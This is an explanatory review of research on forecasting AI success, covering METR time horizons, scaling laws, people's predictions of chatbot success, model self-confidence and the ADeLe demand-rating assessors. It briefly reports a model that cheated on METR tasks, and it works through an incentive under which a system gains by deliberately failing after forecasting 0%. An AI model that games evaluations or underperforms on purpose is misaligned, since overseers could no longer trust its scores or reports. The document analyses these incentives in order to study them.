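Progress then sped up. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which quotes METR's data file as of October 2026, gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. The 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon is wide, at 8.5 to 55 hours, because only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. The method failed for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted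 as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

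If horizons had kept doubling every 207 days from o3's 110 minutes, they would have reached about 13 hours after 19 months. A work week is roughly 40 hours, so the old trend's estimate was too low by a factor of three. At the newer rate, horizons would reach one month around July 2027, a year before the forecast window opens.

Forecasters who allowed for some acceleration also had trouble. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours and that she now expected more than 100 by December. The reported work week is near the top of her January range and well below her March guess, though the comparison is rough because METR has changed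 the tasks.

The growth rate is more certain than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for errors in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons also depend on which people are timed. When METR tried tasks from its own software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AI agents' success matched what the contractors' times would predict. A manager who predicts an agent's success from an experienced employee's time on the task will therefore expect too much.

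METR's tasks also differ from everyday work in that they are designed to be self-contained and are mostly checked by programs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their staff use AI. He put the extrapolated 80% horizon for September 2026 at 26.7 hours, but the company data implied only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The gap is partly due to his method, because he derived the 26.7 hours from a general index of AI capabilities, not from METR's measurements. However, METR's 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview is still about 15 times the OpenAI figure.

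The research organisation Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Forecasts based on how long tasks take humans therefore seem to transfer poorly to work unlike METR's tasks, even if the trend on those tasks continues.

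### Forecasting a model before anyone trains it

Scaling laws predict how good a planned model will be from the resources that go into it. The usual target is *test loss*, a measure of how badly a language model predicts unseen text. It is the log-loss from the previous section, applied to each successive word or part of a word. Over a wide range, loss falls as a power of the training compute $C$:

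$$L\approx a\,C^{-b},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\log L\approx\log a-b\log C$$

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line. If $b$ were 0.05, for example, ten times the compute would lower the loss by about 11%. Similar lines relate loss to the amount of training data and the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model). A developer can train several small models, measure their losses, and extend the line through them to predict the loss of a model that uses a thousand times as much compute.

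But users mostly want to know whether a model can do algebra or summarise a contract, and these abilities change less regularly than loss does. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that, as models grow, accuracy rises steadily on some tasks, levels off on others and falls on a few. The paper trains a neural network to forecast accuracy from a model's results so far and its losses on individual pieces of text. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for logistic scaling laws. Because it needs earlier results from the model, it can guide a training run under way but can't replace a forecast made before the run starts.

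Training after the main run makes performance even harder to predict. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar compute can differ substantially in reasoning or in following instructions, partly because developers use different data and fine-tuning methods. It therefore estimates the performance that a given compute budget can be expected to make attainable, instead of the average model's score. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* handles the same irregularity by not assuming that every task follows one type of curve.

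Outsiders often don't know how much compute a company has used, but they know when it released each model. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six forecasting methods on 38 models, fitting each method to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The best method used a straight line to predict a general ability score from release date, then an S-shaped curve to predict each benchmark score from that ability score. Its typical error for leading models was about 8 percentage points, compared with 12 for predicting scores directly from compute. Release date probably predicts scores well because it reflects both growing compute and better algorithms.

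Pimpale and colleagues also found that a model's score depends heavily on the software around it, so a forecast for "the next model" is incomplete unless it specifies that software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, with their simple set-up and 62% with the best public one. Their forecasts for simple and optimised set-ups in January 2026 differ by 33 percentage points.

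### Why a good average leaves the next request open

Suppose METR's curve puts an agent's success rate on two-hour tasks at 50%. The agent might have an even chance on every such task, or it might always succeed on half of them and always fail on the rest. The curve is the same in both cases, but only in the second could a user with a better predictor identify which tasks to give the agent.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* suggests that an agent's success depends partly on the task and partly on chance. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Forecasting a 50% chance of success for every task gives a Brier score of 0.25. A predictor that could recognise the three groups would score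 0 on the first two and at most 0.25 on the mixed group, for an average of at most 0.083. At least two thirds of what looks like chance would then come from missing information about the task. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because METR runs each task only about six times, and an agent with a 90% chance of success would pass all six runs about half the time.

Averages are easier to forecast than individual outcomes because individual surprises cancel out. If a system has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of 1,000 independent requests, its success rate will almost always be within about three percentage points of 50%. A company can use that forecast to budget for corrections, but an employee making one request still has only a 50% chance of success.

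Scaling laws give a user even less information. In the agenda's notation, they usually estimate $\hat p(V\mid s)$, which doesn't depend on the instance $i$, so every request to the same model gets the same forecast. Zhou and colleagues see growing interest in scaling laws for single instances. These could also take thinking time as an input, which would help a user avoid paying for a hundred seconds of reasoning when five will probably be enough, or when even a hundred won't help.

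### One problem or several?

The scheme ranges from filtering prompts, much as email is filtered for spam, to forecasting the future of the whole AI industry. These can arguably be treated as one research problem because every forecast has the same form. Someone picks an indicator, estimates its probability from features of the instance, system and user, and scores the estimate against the outcome. Researchers can therefore reuse methods from one case in another, as Nguyen and Fithian did when they applied proper scoring rules and techniques from educational testing to METR's curves.

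Although these predictions share a form, they differ greatly in how much evidence is available to test them. A moderation filter processes thousands of prompts a day, so its designers can measure its error and compare it with rivals, whereas a forecast of AI capabilities in 2030 can be checked against only one outcome. $\mathbb{Q}$ is an average over a distribution of cases, so nobody can estimate it well from a single case. Long-range forecasters have to assume that a trend will continue, and METR's doubling time shows how quickly that assumption can fail. Forecasts can also change what they predict, for example if a warning about dependency leads people to use a chatbot less. Zhou and colleagues list such causal loops among their open questions, along with how to connect predictions for single instances to predictions for whole benchmarks.

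The scheme seems to supply a common vocabulary for at least two different problems. One is predicting where an existing system will succeed, and researchers can test those predictions repeatedly on new instances. The other is forecasting systems that don't exist yet, where data are few and conditions keep changing. Time horizons partly connect the two, because a forecaster can extrapolate $h$ to a future date and put it into the success curve to estimate the chance that a future agent will complete a task of a given length. That forecast is subject to the uncertainty of the trend, and it still treats all tasks of the same length alike.

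## How well do people, and the systems themselves, predict success?

Most predictions of whether an AI system will succeed come from its users, who make one each time they decide whether to give it a task. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, cite a study in which highly trained consultants with access to GPT-4 became less productive when they misjudged whether it could do a task.

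The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini turned such predictions into a game, *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (2023). Players saw 28 questions, from the capital of France to the best move in a chess position, and entered the probability that GPT-4, as first released, would answer each one correctly. The game scored the forecasts by log-loss, so a player who left every forecast at 50% got 0.69.

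Carlini's results page lists players' average loss on each of the 28 questions. The average was above 0.69, the loss from a 50% prediction, on every question except the capital of France (0.12) and a calculus question (0.56). The mean over all the questions was about 1.40, the loss from giving the actual outcome a 25% chance. Players did worse on tic-tac-toe (2.2) than on chess (1.4).

Players could have had some idea of what GPT-4 could do and still had losses this high. A wrong forecast made with 99.9% confidence has a log-loss of 6.9, so a player who was always that confident and was right four times out of five would average about 1.38. Pacchiardi and colleagues summarise the game as showing that people only marginally beat random guessing. That may be true of how often players' forecasts were on the correct side of 50%, but their log-loss would have been lower if they had left every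 forecast at 50%. The questions were probably also harder to predict than ordinary ones, since Carlini asked readers to send in examples of GPT-4's surprising strengths and weaknesses.

### Judging a machine by human difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux, two Harvard economists, ran a more controlled test. They gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to people online and to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems and the average person solved 67%. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty for people, so how hard people found a problem was almost no help in predicting whether ChatGPT would solve it.

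The researchers then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's success on ten problems each, and 222 others to predict the success of a randomly chosen person. Everyone tried the problems before making a forecast. The average forecast for ChatGPT was 80%, close to the true 82%. But forecasts fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to about 65% on the hardest, while ChatGPT's actual success rate stayed roughly the same.

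Zhou and colleagues cite this study for an average Brier score of about 0.25, against 0.15 for a calibrated predictor. Dreyfuss and Raux report regression slopes in their main account of the experiment, and neither figure appears there. The 0.15 matches the score for forecasting ChatGPT's average, 82%, on every problem ($0.82\times0.18\approx0.148$). If the 0.25 is also right, the participants did no better than someone who always answered 50%, and would have scored better by always answering 82%.

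Dreyfuss and Raux call the underlying mistake *human projection*. In their model, people assume that an agent has a single level of ability, and that its chance of success rises with its ability and falls with the difficulty of the task. They don't know how difficult a task is for an AI system, so they partly substitute its difficulty for humans:

$$\tilde\delta=\lambda\,\delta_H+(1-\lambda)\,\delta_A$$

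Here $\delta_H$ is the task's difficulty for people, $\delta_A$ its difficulty for the AI system, and $\tilde\delta$ the difficulty the person perceives. The degree of projection, $\lambda$, runs from 0 to 1. At $\lambda=1$, people assume that whatever is hard for them is hard for the AI system.

This explains why a single surprise can change people's trust so much. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong agent solves 98% of easy problems and 70% of hard ones, and a weak agent solves 80% and 20%. Someone who sees one result and applies Bayes' rule should then believe the following:

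| Result seen | Chance that the agent is strong | Forecast for another hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45% |
| Solves an easy problem | 55% | 48% |
| Solves a hard problem | 78% | 59% |
| Fails a hard problem | 27% | 34% |
| Fails an easy problem | 9% | 25% |

This reasoning is sensible about a student, since strong students rarely fail easy problems, but it was wrong about ChatGPT, which failed easy problems about as often as hard ones.

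Participants did reason this way. The researchers showed them one problem that ChatGPT had solved or failed, then asked them to revise their forecast of whether it would solve a different, hard problem. Forecasts rose about 13 percentage points more when ChatGPT had solved a hard problem than when it had solved an easy one. They fell about 5 points more when it had failed an easy problem than when it had failed a hard one.

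Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the same kind of inference across 79 tasks, including mathematics, literature and law. They asked people online how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered another question, and let them revise their estimate. When the questions were paired randomly, most people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used more of those. They collected 18,972 judgements in total.

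BERT could predict from the text of the questions whether someone would revise an estimate, with an AUROC of 0.81, so people's generalisations are fairly regular even where they are wrong. It predicted an average chance of revision of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, which suggests that people react more to failure.

People seem to keep believing in a single general ability despite experience. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), an experiment on how people judge themselves, other people and AI agents, participants expected an agent's different abilities to be highly correlated even after they had seen evidence against it. People also project their own preferences onto AI. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, and their average predictions were much closer to what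 people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

Human ratings of difficulty can predict AI errors, as a 2024 study in *Nature* found for several language models. Dreyfuss and Raux also warn against generalising from the older version of ChatGPT they studied. Whether projecting human difficulty onto an AI system misleads people therefore depends on the system and the task.

### What people do with their forecasts

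Projection can lead people to use an AI system for the wrong tasks. In Dreyfuss and Raux's theory, someone who projects completely never settles on using AI for one kind of task and people for another. If the AI system beats people on hard problems, this person concludes that it has more ability and expects it to do better on easy problems too.

To test this, the researchers gave 117 participants two sets of problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI system solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to use the AI system only for the hard set. Participants practised on 60 problems, each time choosing a person or the AI system and seeing whether their choice succeeded. They then made a final choice for each set.

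Among participants who saw the AI system with the name Morgan and a human-like logo, 34% gave it both sets and 55% chose the best policy. When Dreyfuss and Raux presented the same system as a "black box", 15% gave it both sets and 73% chose the best policy. An earlier sample of 309 people also gave the black box both sets less often, but didn't choose the best policy more often. The researchers think many people in that sample had misjudged which set was harder for people, so they labelled the sets as grade-school and high-school problems in the second sample.

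Zhou and colleagues describe the participants as delegating either everything to the AI system or nothing, which is what the theory predicts for someone who projects completely. But in the experiment with labelled sets, most participants found the right mix, even with Morgan.

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested how parents react to the mistakes of Dewey, a chatbot for questions about pregnancy and children. They showed 905 current or expectant parents real but useless answers from Dewey. One group saw mistakes that a person might make, and the other saw stranger mistakes that were equally useless. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install it is an understandable mistake, while a recommendation of baby food is a strange one. Afterwards, 49% of the first group chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of the second. The strange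 mistakes therefore put more parents off a chatbot whose answers were judged helpful 95% of the time, according to one of the researchers on the podcast *Colloquy*.

In principle, poor forecasts can even make a more capable model worse for its users. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all of mathematics, and then get more wrong answers than a user who gives the first model only arithmetic.

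To see whether this happens with real models, they scored people's expectations of eight language models. For one question, the score is

$$\ell_\alpha=y\,b+\alpha(1-y)(1-b),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and $b$ is a person's belief that it will. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much wrong answers matter. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha=1$ gives a threshold of 50% and $\alpha=99$ one of 99%. The researchers averaged the score over 500 random pairs of questions, scaled it to lie between 0 and 1, and used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs. Three of the models scored as follows (higher is better):

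| Threshold | GPT-4 | Llama-2 (70B) | Alpaca (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 has the best score of all eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

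The evidence for this reversal is weak. At the 99% threshold, almost all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the score is roughly people's average doubt about questions the model got wrong. The score was 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca, a small difference for a sample of 500 pairs. It also covers random questions, not the ones a cautious user would choose to ask. Still, people seem to have been no better at anticipating GPT-4's errors than those of Alpaca, a much weaker model. At $\alpha=1$, the score is one minus the absolute difference between belief and outcome. This isn't a proper scoring rule, but Vafa and colleagues found similar results with log-loss.

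### Asking the system itself

An AI system can also estimate its own chance of success. A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for each possible next token. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the letter it picks can serve as its confidence. For a longer answer, one can multiply the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(\text{answer})=\prod_k p(\text{token}_k\mid\text{question, earlier tokens})$$

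This gives the probability of one wording. If a model writes "Paris" half the time and "It's Paris" 40% of the time, neither wording has a probability above 50%, although the model gives the same answer at least 90% of the time. One remedy is to ask the question several times and group the answers that mean the same thing. Another is to ask the model to state its confidence in words, such as "I am 80% sure".

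Token probabilities and repeated answers are available only once the model has started to answer, so for an anticipative forecast the model has to estimate its chance of success beforehand. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to make such forecasts without reference to any particular answer. The forecasts were satisfactory overall but less reliable on new kinds of task.

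Language models' token probabilities were becoming better calibrated until developers began to train the models on human preferences. According to Zhou and colleagues, this training significantly degraded calibration, and GPT-4 is the best-known case. A likely reason is that the objective changes. A model first learns to predict text by minimising log-loss, which rewards calibrated probabilities. Preference training rewards answers that people like, with no comparable reward for calibration.

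Operators can repair some of this damage. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence on questions it gets right 80% of the time, and 85% on questions it gets right 60% of the time. Its numbers are too high but still in the right order, so an operator with a record of past answers can convert 95% to 80% and 85% to 60%.

Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pawitan and Holmes, which found that different ways of extracting a model's confidence agreed poorly with each other and only partly indicated whether its answers were correct. Even good estimates may not reach the user. The same paper cites a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, in which people who read a model's explanation for a statement couldn't reliably judge whether the statement was correct, even when the model's token probabilities were well calibrated.

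### The case against self-prediction

Zhou and colleagues accept self-prediction as an option but generally prefer a separate predictor. One reason is that getting the system's token probabilities requires running it, even on requests that it will predictably fail. This objection is weaker when the system makes its forecast before attempting the task, because reading a request and producing one number takes far less computation than running an agent for hours.

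They also argue that a system's self-assessment is too narrow. It can draw on the system's own training data, but not on how other systems did on similar tasks. It usually covers only whether the system will perform well, while an operator can train separate predictors for safety, fairness or any other indicator. But a system's internal state may contain information that an outsider lacks. Pacchiardi and colleagues let the assessors in their benchmark use a model's internal activations as it processes the question, but not its answer.

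A more basic objection is that performing well and reporting honestly can conflict. Suppose developers give a system one point for each success and subtract $w$ times the Brier penalty on its forecast. On a task where its chance of success is $q$, an honest forecast followed by a real attempt scores $q-wq(1-q)$ on average. A forecast of 0% followed by deliberate failure scores 0. Deliberate failure therefore scores higher whenever $w>1/(1-q)$. With $w=2$, the system scores higher by deliberately failing any task where its chance of success is below 50%. Developers can remove this particular incentive by keeping $w$ at 1 or below.

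The influence of users is harder to remove. If people reward confident replies, a system trained on their feedback may learn to overstate its chances of success. Zhou and colleagues warn that such feedback loops between model and user are among the main causes of deception and manipulation. A separate assessor trained only on recorded outcomes is not rewarded for sounding confident.

The evidence is mixed on whether models or external assessors predict success more accurately. Zhou and colleagues report that four GPT-3 models estimated their own success slightly more accurately than an external assessor did. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Schellaert and colleagues, covering more than 100 tasks, in which the assessor predicted success better than the models' own confidence did. The GPT-3 models and their assessor also had different information, because the models had already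 produced their answers while the assessor had to judge beforehand.

Zhou and colleagues go further and argue that confidence in single tokens or actions can't reliably predict whether a whole task will succeed. The models that Kadavath and colleagues trained are a partial counterexample because they forecast their success before answering, though only on single questions. An agent that works for a day depends on files, websites and its own earlier decisions, most of which it hasn't seen when it makes its forecast. Results from question answering, most of them from before 2025, therefore don't show how well current agents can predict their success on long tasks.

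Operators can combine the two kinds of predictor by using a system's self-estimate as one of the inputs to an external assessor. The assessor can learn from past results how reliable the self-estimate is on each kind of task.

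## How does a trained assessor work, and how accurate is it?

*Training on the Test Set*, in which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed the assessor, is named after a practice that machine learning researchers normally forbid. If a system trains on its test questions, its score no longer indicates how it will do on others. An assessor also trains on the base system's test questions, but it learns where that system fails rather than how to answer them.

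Suppose a company wants an assessor for its chatbot. It runs the chatbot on several thousand questions and marks each answer 1 for right or 0 for wrong. It then describes each question by features it can know before the chatbot answers, such as the subject, the length or the words used. The company can use any standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes to estimate the probability of a right answer from these features. If the marks lie on a continuous scale, the assessor predicts the mark itself instead of a probability, as *Beyond the high score* (2025) explains.

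The company then needs to test the assessor on questions it held back. If the assessor learns from several systems at once, the same question could appear in both its training and test sets with different systems' results, and the assessor could have learned that this particular question is hard. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) avoids this by keeping every test question out of the training set.

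Predicting results on held-back questions from the same tests is still the easy case. Customers will ask about things the tests didn't cover, so a harder check is to hold back whole tasks or benchmarks and see whether the assessor can predict results on them.

### Two early assessors

One of the first assessors predicted success in Animal-AI, a simulated arena where software agents search for rewards in tests modelled on animal experiments. According to Zhou and colleagues, always forecasting each agent's average success rate gave a Brier score of 0.176, and adding features of the individual test reduced it to 0.148. The skill score is $1-0.148/0.176\approx0.16$, so the assessor closed about a sixth of the gap between the averages and perfect forecasts. The gain is modest, but the averages are a demanding baseline because they already separate strong agents from weak ones. The whole improvement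 therefore came from the test features.

The external assessor that came slightly behind the GPT-3 models' self-estimates was a small language model, which a 2022 study trained to judge data-wrangling requests in advance. Rejecting the cases it rated worst avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. Zhou and colleagues report that this raised accuracy from 55.2% to 69.2%. The figures agree, as a count per 1,000 requests shows:

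| | Correct | Wrong | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 552 | 448 | 1,000 | 55.2% |
| Rejected | 8 | 206 | 214 | 3.9% |
| Accepted | 544 | 242 | 786 | 69.2% |

The assessor was almost always right about the requests it rejected, so the company would have saved a fifth of its computing costs while losing very few correct answers. It was much less useful for guaranteeing correct answers, because 31% of the accepted requests still got wrong ones.

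### Rating what a question demands

An assessor trained on arenas and rewards can't predict how an AI will perform on a legal question. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues looked for features that apply to any question. Their method is called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". *Nature* published the final version of the paper on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

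ADeLe rates each question on 18 scales. Eleven measure cognitive demands, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension, working out what other people think, and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. Five measure the knowledge required in areas from everyday life to the natural sciences. The other two are *atypicality*, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared on the internet or in a textbook, and *volume*, which is based on the logarithm of the time a competent person would need to answer it.

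The team includes volume and atypicality because test designers can make a question harder or easier without changing the thinking it requires. Someone who gets 95% of simple additions right will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$). A question that asks for all ten is harder, but it doesn't require better arithmetic. For a similar reason, the team adds a nineteenth feature, *unguessability*, which is the chance that a guess will be wrong (75% for a multiple-choice question with four options).

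Each of the 18 scales runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+. To make a 4 in law comparable with a 4 in logic, the team tied the levels to how many people could answer. A question's level is the lowest $l$ for which a group of $10^l$ people would contain at least one who can answer it, in at least 95% of such groups. (The preprint has "highest", which must be a slip, because larger groups are always more likely to contain someone who can.) If a fraction $f$ of people can answer, the condition is

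$$1-(1-f)^{10^l}\ge0.95 .$$

Level 2 therefore requires that at least 3 people in 100 can answer, level 3 about 3 in 1,000, and level 5 about 3 in 100,000. The team used these proportions as a rule of thumb for writing the scales and did not measure them. In practice, the rater works from a written description of each level with three example questions. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, an undergraduate degree and graduate study.

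GPT-4o correctly answered a question in the collection that gives the size of a picture and the width of an enlargement, and asks for the enlargement's length. That question is at level 2 for knowledge of formal sciences, which include mathematics. GPT-4o failed a question at level 5 for quantitative reasoning, which asks whether there is a certain kind of polynomial that can tell perfect squares from other whole numbers.

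GPT-4o also did the rating. For each question and scale, it received a description of the levels, reasoned step by step and gave a whole number from 0 to 5. Rating 16,108 questions on 18 scales produced 289,944 ratings, far more than the team could have paid people to produce.

The questions come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, including law school admission tests, chemistry problems, medical calculations and olympiad mathematics. The team chose benchmarks on which models comparable to GPT-4 scored below 75%, and started with 21,996 questions. It removed those that GPT-4o rated as clearly subjective, ambiguous or having a wrong answer in the key. It then removed about 12% of the remainder because two language models disagreed, or were unsure, about whether GPT-4o's answer was right. Together, these steps removed 27% of the questions and made the marks more reliable. A manual check of 100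 marks found 98 correct. However, ADeLe's results don't cover the vague requests that people send chatbots.

### Ability profiles

The team ran 15 language models on all the questions, from an early GPT-3 descendant with 1.3 billion parameters to OpenAI's o1. For each model and scale, they plotted the success rate against the demand level and fitted a falling S-shaped curve. Each curve uses only questions on which no other demand is higher, because a question that requires some chemistry but more difficult logic would distort the chemistry curve. The model's *ability* on a scale is the demand level at which the curve crosses 50%.

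Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If someone repeated the level 5 questions 500 times, this average would fall below 40%, but the curve and the ability would not change. Ability scores therefore avoid the problem with averages that Burnell and colleagues illustrated with 1,000 easy trials. They still depend partly on the test, however, because the curves are affected by how demands happen to occur together in the collection, according to the supplement to the *Nature* article.

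A model's 18 abilities make up its *profile*, which can explain results that look contradictory. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 solved 61.8% of the easier half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, and 13.3% of the harder half. One could cite these scores as evidence both for and against the claim that the model can reason. In ADeLe's ratings, the reasoning demands are mostly level 3 in the easier half and level 4 in the harder half. The model's ability lies in that range, where its curve is steepest, so a difference of one level has a large effect on its score.

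### How accurate the predictions are

The team trained a *random forest*, which is a collection of decision trees, for each of the 15 models to predict its success on individual questions. Each tree puts a question through a series of tests, such as whether its logical reasoning level is above 3, and then estimates the chance of success. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the data, and the forest averages their estimates.

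The team compared these assessors with two that work from the question's text. One was a random forest given the average of the embeddings (numerical codes) for the question's words. The other was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, fine-tuned to predict success. The table gives the preprint's AUROC (higher is better) and expected calibration error (lower is better). Both are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

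| Assessor | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.747 / 0.037 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.480 / 0.114 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 / 0.043 | 0.788 / 0.075 | 0.692 / 0.121 |

The published figures for the demand ratings are nearly identical. In the supplement, the AUROC is 0.838 on familiar tasks, 0.811 on unfamiliar tasks, and 0.747 on unfamiliar benchmarks. The calibration error is 0.024 on unfamiliar tasks and 0.038 on unfamiliar benchmarks. Two of the supplement's captions seem to swap "task" and "benchmark", which makes unfamiliar benchmarks look easier to predict than unfamiliar tasks.

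On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama ranks questions as well as the demand ratings. The ratings do better on calibration and on unfamiliar material. Once they exist, they also take much less computing time to use. Training and testing the random forest took 4 seconds on a laptop processor, while the Llama assessor took about 300 hours on a graphics processor.

An AUROC of 0.84 is hard to translate into a decision. The supplement's calibration plots show how many questions received each range of forecasts, which allows a rough estimate of what would happen if a user rejected every question with a predicted chance of success below 50%. On familiar tasks, this would reject 24% of the questions for GPT-4o, avoid about 60% of its failures, and raise its accuracy from 71% to about 85% on the questions that remain. For o1, it would reject only 8% of the questions, avoid about a third of the failures,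 and raise accuracy from 84% to about 88%. About two thirds of o1's failures would therefore come on questions where the assessor predicted at least a 50% chance of success, even though its probabilities were well calibrated.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a wider audience, reports "approximately 88% accuracy" for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and that the method works even on unfamiliar tasks. In the preprint, the AUROCs for these two models are 0.882 and 0.870 on familiar tasks, and 0.852 and 0.843 on unfamiliar ones. The 88% therefore appears to be an AUROC for familiar tasks, which is different from the share of forecasts that are correct.

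Microsoft also attributes the predictions to comparing a model's ability profile with a task's demands. But the random forests never receive the profile. They learn directly from the ratings and the model's past results. The supplement does test a formula that uses the profile. With $a_i$ for the model's ability on scale $i$, $d_i$ for the question's demand and $g$ for the chance of guessing right, the forecast is

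$$\left[\frac1{19}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{18}\sigma(a_i-d_i)^r+g^r\right)\right]^{1/r},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from METR's curve. Each $\sigma(a_i-d_i)$ is the chance of success if only that demand mattered, and the formula takes a kind of average. With $r=1$ it is the ordinary average, and lower values of $r$ give more influence to the scales on which the model falls short. The best of the three values tested, $r=0.25$, gave an AUROC of 0.757 and a calibration error of 0.106. A profile is thus a reasonable guide to which questions a model will find hard, but a poor source of probabilities.

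### Telling hard benchmarks from easy ones

These AUROCs pool questions from all 20 benchmarks, and some benchmarks are much harder than others. An assessor could therefore score well by recognising the kind of test a question comes from. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of the questions in one benchmark and 30% in another of the same size. An assessor that predicts a 90% chance of a correct answer for every question in the first and a 30% chance for every question in the second has an AUROC of 0.81, although it can't distinguish between questions in the same benchmark.

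The word-embedding assessor seems to have worked largely in this way. Its AUROC was 0.805 on familiar tasks but 0.480 on unfamiliar benchmarks, slightly worse than guessing. For GPT-4o it fell to 0.398. The words that had indicated an easy benchmark in training were misleading on other benchmarks.

The demand ratings hold up far better, so they must capture something more general. The supplement's experiments with smaller sets of features help to show how much:

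| Features given to the random forest (AUROC) | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| The six most important | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

Atypicality, volume and unguessability don't describe any particular ability, yet on familiar tasks an assessor using only these three features achieves about 70% of the full assessor's improvement over guessing. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues see this as a flaw in the benchmarks, whose questions vary in difficulty for reasons unrelated to what they are meant to measure. It is also a reason to be cautious about the assessor, since these features may matter less for success on the requests people actually make.

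For the overall difficulty rating in the last row, GPT-4o rated the difficulty of each question from 1 to 5. On unfamiliar benchmarks, this single rating does slightly better than the fine-tuned Llama, and using all 19 features instead raises AUROC by only 0.05. For the six models in the study that reason at length before answering, the 19 features raise the average AUROC on unfamiliar benchmarks only from 0.69 to 0.70, and the single rating is better for two of the six.

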